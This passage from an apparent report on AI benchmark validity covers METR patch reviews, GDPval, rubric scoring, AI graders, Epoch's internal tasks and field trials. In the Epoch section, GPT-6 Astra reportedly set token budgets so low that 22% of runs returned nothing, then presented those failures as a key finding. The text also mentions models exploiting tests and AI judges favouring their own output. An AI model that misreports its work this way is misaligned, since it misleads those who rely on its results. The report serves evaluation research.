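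METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise. Each agent submitted one patch, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

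METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Its side check supports this, since the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed, and a test that can reject good work won't do so every time. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrongful rejection could also be as high as 19%, in which case the real gap is smaller than METR's figure.

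METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, looked at how much work remains after the tests pass. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had missing or incorrect documentation.

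METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original developers took 1.3 hours over the whole task, so about a third of the work was left. Four patches are too few for a reliable estimate, and both projects have unusually strict standards. But the result suggests that repair time is a more useful measure than a yes-or-no decision. A patch that needs 26 minutes of repair may still save a developer time, if working out what to repair doesn't take another hour.

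### Blind comparison with a professional

Most professions have no equivalent of a software test suite. For GDPval, the benchmark of office deliverables, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts from the relevant occupation compare work by models and human professionals. Each expert saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a professional, then ranked the products, with ties allowed, and explained the ranking.

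Expert grading takes a lot of time. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert work or more.

The experts often disagreed. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0 if the expert preferred the professional and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then the average of

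1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

which came to 71%. Two graders who tossed coins would get 50%, so 71% is fairly modest. When other experts looked again at products by GPT-5 that had lost, about 23% of their ratings put the model's product ahead after all. With nine verdicts per task, much of this noise averages out in a model's overall score, but a single verdict on a single task is weak evidence.

To reduce the cost of grading, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which they describe as within five points of human agreement. Chance agreement would be 50%, however, and the grader's margin above that was only about three-quarters of the human margin. It agreed less with the experts when it graded strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of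 the 220 tasks, in some cases because they needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Such clues could have swayed an expert with a low or high opinion of AI.

Results varied greatly with the type of file. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets, 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. The Decoder thinks good layout probably swayed the experts even where the content was no better. That may be part of the explanation, but different occupations produce different types of file, so the plain-text tasks may have been harder for the model.

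An experiment with GPT-5 gives somewhat better evidence that appearance matters. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. But in the same prompt they also told it to check its work for correctness, so better content may account for some of the gain.

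Whether appearance should count depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A client will look at the slides, so their layout is part of the work. But if the benchmark is meant to measure the accuracy of a financial analysis, the experts should mark accuracy separately so that an attractive chart doesn't affect that score.

### What a win rate shows

GDPval scores have risen quickly. In the first results, from September 2025, the top model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The top model reached about 74% in updated results presented by Patwardhan and colleagues in 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a stronger model, don't include GDPval.

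More recent rankings compare models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks and gives each model an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

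of comparisons. A lead of nine points gives 51%, and the margins of error are about 25 points, so the two are practically level. No professional has a rating on this scale, so it can't show whether any of the models would beat one.

The original win rate compares the system with an experienced professional, which makes it more informative for a buyer. But the rate depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, distinguishes wins alone from wins plus ties. A system that tied every time would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

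A win rate also doesn't show how good the products are. Suppose ten professionals and two AI systems do the same set of tasks. On every task, the first system's product is better than those of eight professionals and worse than those of the other two. The second system's product beats all ten on 80% of the tasks, but on the rest it is unusable and loses to all ten. Both systems win 80% of their comparisons with the professionals. An office might rely on the first with light supervision, but somebody would have to check everything the second produced. And if most of the professionals did a task badly, a product better than theirs might still not be good enough.

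The saving from using a system depends on this checking. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the product and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review, *w* the win rate and *H* the professional's own time. On average *R* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404, so a model saves time only if it wins more than about 109 / 404, or 27%, of its comparisons. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times as fast with review and repairs. If *w* were 85%, the expert would be about 2.4 times as fast. This assumes that the reviewer catches every bad product, and it leaves out the cost of the catastrophic ones.

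### Why an average mark can mislead

A rubric gives more detail than a win rate because it shows which requirements a product met. It also lets several graders grade the same product against the same list. But builders usually publish an average score, which can hide how many products are usable.

Suppose a tax return has 20 required items, such as the right filing status and every source of income, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. (These figures are invented.) Its average mark is 95%. The chance that a return has all 20 right is

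0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

64% of the returns contain at least one error. For 90% of returns to be error-free, the system would have to get each item right about 99.5% of the time.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, and the average score doesn't show how they cluster. If every 20-item return has exactly one error, the average is 95%, but no return is fully correct. If 95% of returns are perfect and the system fails every item on the rest, the average is also 95%. Builders can avoid this problem by counting how many work products meet the whole standard.

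They then have to choose the standard, and a small change to it can matter a lot. If errors are independent, allowing one per return raises the pass rate from 36% to 74%. DAYJOB, the tax benchmark, requires 95% of the criteria, so it would allow one miss out of 20. That is reasonable if the miss is a page number, but not if it is a second job.

Weights are meant to reflect how much each criterion matters. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals in law and finance to write 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria weighted from −10 to 10. A positive weight rewards something the answer should contain, and a negative one penalises something it shouldn't, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Weights of −8 or below are for errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical".

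A weighted sum lets good points make up for a fatal error. A lawyer can cite every relevant statute and still lose the case by missing the filing deadline. If the positive criteria for that task add up to 100 points and missing the deadline subtracts 10, an answer that earns all 100 but misses the deadline still gets 90%.

The alternative is to let certain failures cancel everything else. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a legal AI company, a piece of work that meets every criterion but contains a serious invented fact gets no credit. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, do something similar for software. They had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write down what they would require before merging a change. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The other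 criteria are weighted and count only if the patch passes every blocker.

FrontierCode also checks things that ordinary tests miss. A program checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files a patch may change. Where correct solutions may use different names, a language model adapts the tests to the patch, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

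Deciding what counts as a blocker still takes judgement. In one task, the agent must replace a project's warning messages with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the patch failed on a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Many maintainers would ask for a correction, but some would probably merge the patch and fix it themselves. In June 2026 the same model had the top score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, which reflects this kind of strict grading as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

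Strict rules also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of satisfied items, a perfect product with 20 required items passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The criteria may also be wrong. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, so a typical rubric of 16 or 17 contains about one that another expert would dispute. Builders should therefore keep the list of fatal errors short and have a second person confirm each score of zero. They can still publish the average to track progress and see where a system loses marks.

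Other benchmark builders could copy how Lu and colleagues test their rubrics. The author of each task tries to get a pass with deliberately bad work, then writes a good solution that differs from the model answer and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores reflect the differences. All this takes more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks.

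### AI graders

Most teams can't afford to have experts mark thousands of work products against a 20-item rubric, so they usually use a language model instead. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

When the criteria are clear and the field is familiar, AI graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In PRBench, the average kappa between GPT-4.1 and the experts was 0.605 over 101 tasks, compared with 0.589 between two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a kappa of 0.535 with the experts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that AI graders agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often when marks were only yes or no than when partial credit was allowed. Part of that gain comes from chance, because even random marks match more often with two options than with three, but yes-or-no criteria also leave less room for interpretation.

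AI judges agree less with people on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the clearest comparison, because the same five AI judges and the same three people rated the same answers. It reports that on task quality, agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people themselves. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

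AI graders may also be less reliable on work by AI systems, which is the work they have to mark in a benchmark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether an AI judge could replace a randomly chosen human reviewer, which required a replacement score of at least 0.5. Compared against the marks of the expert who created each task, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.00 on solutions written by AI. A builder who tests a grader only on old exam scripts could miss this problem. However, the human reviewers were not very consistent either, and their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 24 points apart on average.

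Some grading errors favour particular developers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters gave products made with GPT models an average of 3.52 and those made with Claude models 3.40. The AI judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56. It scored both too high, but the GPT products more so, which widened their lead from 0.12 to 0.29. The order of the two families stayed the same, but it could have changed if the human scores had been closer.

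Other graders are too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that when experts judged a criterion unmet, AI judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the AI judges also marked many criteria as unmet that experts considered met. If work had to meet every criterion to pass, such a grader would reject a lot of good work.

Running a grader twice doesn't reveal any of these problems. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave almost the same marks every time, but those marks correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Using several judges may help. The same paper cites another study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human judgments better than one large judge did. But in the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts 69% of the time, compared with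 75% for the best single judge.

So a builder can't assume a grader is reliable because someone else's paper found it to be. Before using one, they should have at least two experts mark a sample of work from several of the AI systems being tested, then compare the grader's marks with the experts' for each system and each kind of criterion. They should also avoid relying on a single grader from a company whose models are in the test.

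### The case for automatic scoring

Builders still prefer tests, even though tests miss a lot. METR's *Research Update* criticises tests but also describes their practical advantages: they run quickly, anyone can reuse them and nobody has to review the results by hand. A developer can run them every night to see whether a change made a system better or worse. With expert graders who take an hour per comparison, the same developer might get an answer only once or twice a year.

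Automatic scores are also hard to dispute. A company that dislikes its score can run the program and will get the same result, whereas it can always blame a human grader's taste. That complaint can be fair, since maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had once merged. The tests may also be wrong, but people can read them and show exactly where, which they can't do with an expert's general impression. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could point to the line that required `get_annotation`.

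When a program marks the work, its scores can be repeatable but wrong in the same direction every time. The error may also grow, because developers can train models on any task a program can mark. METR worries that developers who aim for higher test scores will get models that exploit the tests without becoming more useful at work.

A builder can combine methods without contradicting either argument. A program can check everything that has a definite answer, such as whether a tax return adds up and whether the tax authority's software accepts it. A short list of errors that automatically fail a return, such as omitted income, can prevent good formatting from making up for them. Experts can then review a random sample of the work, including some that failed the automatic checks, and say whether they would accept it. If they reject about half of the work that passed, as METR's maintainers did,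 the builder can correct the overall score with the same method that uses a few realistic tasks to correct scores on short ones.

Benchmark designers should ask those experts a question as close as possible to the one they face at work. "Would you sign this and send it to the client?" is better than "Is this good?" because it calls for a decision they make every week instead of a general impression. Epoch AI uses the standard it expects of its own employees, and in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the standard is whether a client would accept the result. Even then, the decision is usually hypothetical. METR's maintainers were reviewing copies of old code, so they didn't have to maintain the patches they approved.

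## Checking the benchmark against real work

A benchmark can have realistic tasks and careful marking and still be wrong about how a system performs at work. Builders can only find out by comparing its scores with evidence from outside the test. There are five usual ways to do this, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Practitioners read the tasks and the marking guide. They can refute the claim that the tasks resemble their work or that the answer key is right, but they can't tell whether a high score predicts anything.
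2. Experts and novices both take the test. If the experts don't score higher, the test probably isn't measuring expertise.
3. The builders compare their scores with those from other tests of the same work. If two tests put the same systems in opposite orders, somebody is drawing too broad a conclusion from at least one of them.
4. An organisation gives the systems its own tasks and marks the results as it would mark its staff's. A poor result refutes the claim that a high benchmark score carries over to that organisation.
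5. Researchers run a field experiment, in which chance decides who works with AI and who works without it. This can refute the claim that a system makes people faster or more successful, which the other four don't test.

Builders can do the first two before any AI system takes the test, and reading alone reveals many faults. Epoch AI has staff who review other people's benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that these reviewers had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and could not grade four others because their builders had published too little.

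Comparing experts with novices is more useful for checking a benchmark when the experts don't score higher than when they do. David Cook argued in *Much ado about differences* (2015) that such comparisons add little to the case for a test, because experts and novices differ in so many ways. Experienced tax preparers would outscore beginners on a tax benchmark, but they would also outscore them on a quiz about tax vocabulary. This matters more for AI models than for people, because a model may use an expert's vocabulary without having an expert's habits. A test that separates experts from novices by their vocabulary could therefore give the model too high a score.

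Agreement between benchmarks has a similar weakness. Two benchmarks that both leave out clients will tend to agree whether or not either predicts how a system deals with clients.

### Epoch AI's own work

Any organisation considering buying an AI system could run the fourth check. Epoch AI did so in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand, using the criteria by which it would judge an employee.

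In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these points on average. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier points. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

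One of the errors would have been hard to notice from the finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would have earned a mark for this under a rubric that required only a clear finding.

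*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six newer models. None reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to grade by hand.

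The most important result for benchmark builders is that Epoch's own tasks gave different results from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index and are roughly level on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In October, the previous versions were level on the tasks and three points apart on the index (169 for GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1). A manager at Epoch who used the index to choose between the November models would have seen no reason to prefer either.

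Eleven tasks are too few to establish how large the difference is. Suppose the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure). The 95% margin of error on the average gap would then be about 20 points, which is larger than the 17-point gap Epoch found. The models' ranking may also depend on the type of work. GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx in the same month, though Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering.

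No model passed any task partly because Epoch chose tasks that models fail, as in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped the charts from the test and now partly automates them in its daily work.

A firm that copies Epoch's method should also have some of its employees' work graded in the same way, without telling the graders which work is whose. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so a firm's own staff may not always meet its standard either. Graders may also be unusually strict about work that is part of their own job.

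### Freelance projects and office deliverables

Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The AI system gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less.

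The same model can score very differently on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In the first published results, both from autumn 2025, GPT-5's work won or tied against a professional's in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, while evaluators accepted 4 of its 240 Remote Labor Index projects (1.7%).

Differences in marking explain little of this gap, since people compared both sets of products with a professional's. The work itself differs more. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, a quarter as long as the average freelance project, and most GDPval products are documents, slides and spreadsheets. Many of the freelance projects need three-dimensional models, drawings, sound or video, which language models of that time handled badly. A client can send back drawings of a house because a single view is missing, and evaluators found incomplete or malformed files in 35.7% of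 the failed projects. They found poor quality in 45.6%.

So the two scores don't contradict each other. It would have been badly wrong to read GDPval's 38.8% as the share of computer-based work that GPT-5 could do, or the 1.7% as its success rate on office documents. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the scores are useful for judging the tests but are of very little use for predicting how today's models would do on either.

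### Logs from inside the AI companies

AI developers have a much larger supply of real tasks to check their benchmarks against, because their researchers hand work to AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this delegation inside the company. Its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

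Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work with METR's time horizons. He uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, and estimates it from benchmark scores. For the same models, this estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but 33 is the fairer number because the higher ratio compares the company's logs with an estimate for the best models anywhere.

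Even a ratio of 33 doesn't measure only how much benchmarks flatter the models. Critics have put it to Naam that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, because the data are missing or the idea is wrong (an invented share). To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, an agent must then succeed at

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 94%

of the possible ones. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, so the benchmark figure and the workplace figure would then describe different levels of reliability.

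Another problem with logs is that people choose what to delegate. Researchers who find that an agent handles short jobs well will start giving it longer ones, so its success rate may stay flat while its ability rises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often, so the rise at that point was large enough to show in the success rate. A company that wants to track progress from its logs should still keep a fixed set of old tasks and rerun them on each new model.

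### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

METR has tried to narrow this gap by adding harder and more open-ended tasks to its largely software-based collection. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

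The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a person by averaging the times of the people who succeeded, and it treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to about 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

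The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR changed its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably followed a slightly different trend. Calibrating new long tasks takes a lot of specialist time. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier to what METR calls "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude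 Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

This unevenness affects METR's conclusions. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results someone can check quickly and reliably. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

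### A lasting gap or a lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt slowly, which will set the pace of AI's effects. On their view, a benchmark made of checkable tasks is likely to become a worse guide to a profession as scores on it rise.

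A plausible cause of the gap is that models are easiest to train on tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, with the newer "reasoning" models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

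Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks that people are confusing two things, being worse at a task and improving slowly at it. He puts open-ended work only a couple of years behind. His reasons are that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. He gives several examples:

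- On a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' ratings have moved steadily closer to experts'. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a test of "research taste", which measures how little computing power a model needs to find a good result by experiment, progress sped up around the start of 2026.
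- On Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

For most of Todd's examples, somebody had to make an open-ended task scorable before anyone could plot a trend, by collecting experts' ratings, measuring computing power or writing a legal rubric. These examples are good evidence that AI also improves where a program can't supply the answer, but weaker evidence about work that nobody has found a way to score, such as deciding which client to turn away. Todd also cites sales, for instance that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, but firms may be buying these systems for the parts of the job that can be checked.

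The two readings are partly compatible, because the gap in task length can grow while the delay stays constant. As an invented example, suppose the longest checkable task that models can manage goes from 1 hour to 10 to 100 in successive years, and open-ended tasks follow the same path one year behind, at 0.1, 1 and 10 hours. Someone comparing the two kinds of work at the same date would see the gap grow from 0.9 hours to 9 to 90. Someone waiting for open-ended work to catch up to a fixed level would see a delay of only one year each time.

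The two sides mainly disagree about whether the delay is getting longer. Answering that requires repeated measurements of the same open-ended tasks, and few exist. Epoch's tasks provide some, but the results so far are mixed. The leading Claude Fable model scored 65% in October and 82% in November, while OpenAI's leading model scored 65% both times. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

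Checkability may not explain where progress accelerated, either. WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch's April analysis, also consists of automatically scored programming tasks, but progress on it didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts there and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't concentrated their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. If Epoch's explanation is right, a builder deciding how far to trust a rising score should ask how closely the tasks resemble what developers train on, as well as whether a program can mark them.

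### Novices in a laboratory

All the evidence so far concerns what AI systems produce. Field experiments measure what people achieve with them, and this can be quite different.

Written biology tests had suggested that models could help a great deal in a laboratory. For the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), specialists wrote 322 questions about problems in practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, even with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts. If a model knows more about laboratory problems than virologists do, it seems reasonable to expect that it could guide a beginner through them.

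*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested this directly. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the novices attempted five practical tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble part of a virologist's work.

The AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing a core set of the tasks. Of the novices with AI, 4 out of 77 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 out of 76 (6.6%) without it. With so few completions, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

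Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and it can't show what effect the much stronger models of late 2026 would have.

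The virology questions and the trial differ at nearly every step. A specialist who writes a question has already noticed that something went wrong and described it in the right terms. A novice may not realise that the cells in a dish are dying. The novice then has to ask the model a useful question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. So the written test could accurately measure what o3 knew and still be a poor basis for a claim about novices.

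### Developers on their own code

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known field trial of AI tools in software development. Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real issues they wanted to work on. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

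Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it (95% interval 2% to 39%). This matters to anyone planning a cheaper study, because a survey of the same developers would have shown a speedup.

The trial compared each developer's issues with other issues of their own, so differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result. But it covered only 16 people, working in large, mature projects they knew extremely well, where AI may help least. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of it did work faster with AI, but a single case is only weak evidence that experience makes the difference.

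METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

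METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI because some tasks and developers were missing from the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some issues because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those issues. Some developers also declined to take part if it meant working without AI half the time. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people agree to work without it on randomly chosen tasks, and those who do are less typical.

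One way around this is to give everybody AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the other group reached in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design can't show how either model compares with working unaided. The pilot also used a single fixed task with an easily measured result, so it lost some of the realism that made the original trial valuable.

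### When the test and the work disagree

When a benchmark and a field result disagree, the benchmark may be wrong, as people often conclude. There are at least three other possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

The field study may have used older models, because experiments take months to run and write up while new models appear every few weeks. When the developer trial's results came out in July 2025, its main models were no longer the best available. Comparing those results with a benchmark score from late 2026 would mean comparing two generations of AI. A fair comparison uses the benchmark scores of the models that people in the study used.

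People may also have used the tool badly. Whether that counts against the benchmark depends on the claim being made. If an employer wants to know what its staff will gain next month, the trial should include the effect of their inexperience. But a trial on people who have barely used the model will understate the danger if a government wants to know what a determined and practised group could do with it. Researchers can estimate the effect of inexperience by training half the participants first, or by recording how long each has used the tool and checking whether results improve with practice.

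Or the two studies may have asked different questions. A software benchmark usually asks whether a system can solve an issue alone, and METR's trial asked whether an expert finishes sooner with its help. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix an issue by hand. The developer spends 35 minutes instructing an AI system and checking what it produces, and half the time has to discard the result and start again (the figures are invented). The average time with AI is

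35 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes,

which is 8% slower than working without it. The system solves 50% of the issues and still costs the developer time, so a good benchmark score and a slowdown can both be correct. If the instructing and checking took 20 minutes instead, the average would fall to 50 minutes without any change in the benchmark score.

The measurement of real work can also be wrong. It usually covers fewer tasks and has larger margins of error than the benchmark. It also has its own biases, for example when developers hold back issues or researchers choose what to delegate. Evidence from a workplace deserves extra weight only for conclusions about similar workplaces, where it requires less extrapolation.

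To find out which explanation is right, builders can change one thing at a time. They can run the field study's models on the benchmark, which removes the difference in model age. They can then have the system attempt the study's real tasks alone and the same experts judge the results. If it fails there too, the problem is in the tasks or the marking, as it was when maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. If it succeeds alone but people still gain nothing from using it, the builders should look at how long people spend writing instructions and checking its work.

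## Revising and retiring a benchmark

A benchmark can agree well with real work when it is new and much less well two years later, even if nobody has changed a task. There are four common causes, and each has its own warning sign:

- The best models run out of room to improve. Their scores bunch together near the highest score that the tasks allow.
- Answers leak into training data. Models do worse on fresh tasks of the same kind, or can recite a solution they should have had to work out.
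- Developers train for the kind of task that the benchmark uses. Scores hold up on fresh tasks of that kind, but the people who use the work see much less improvement.
- The profession changes. New time sheets no longer match the blueprint, or practitioners say that nobody does the task that way any more.

### Scores near the ceiling

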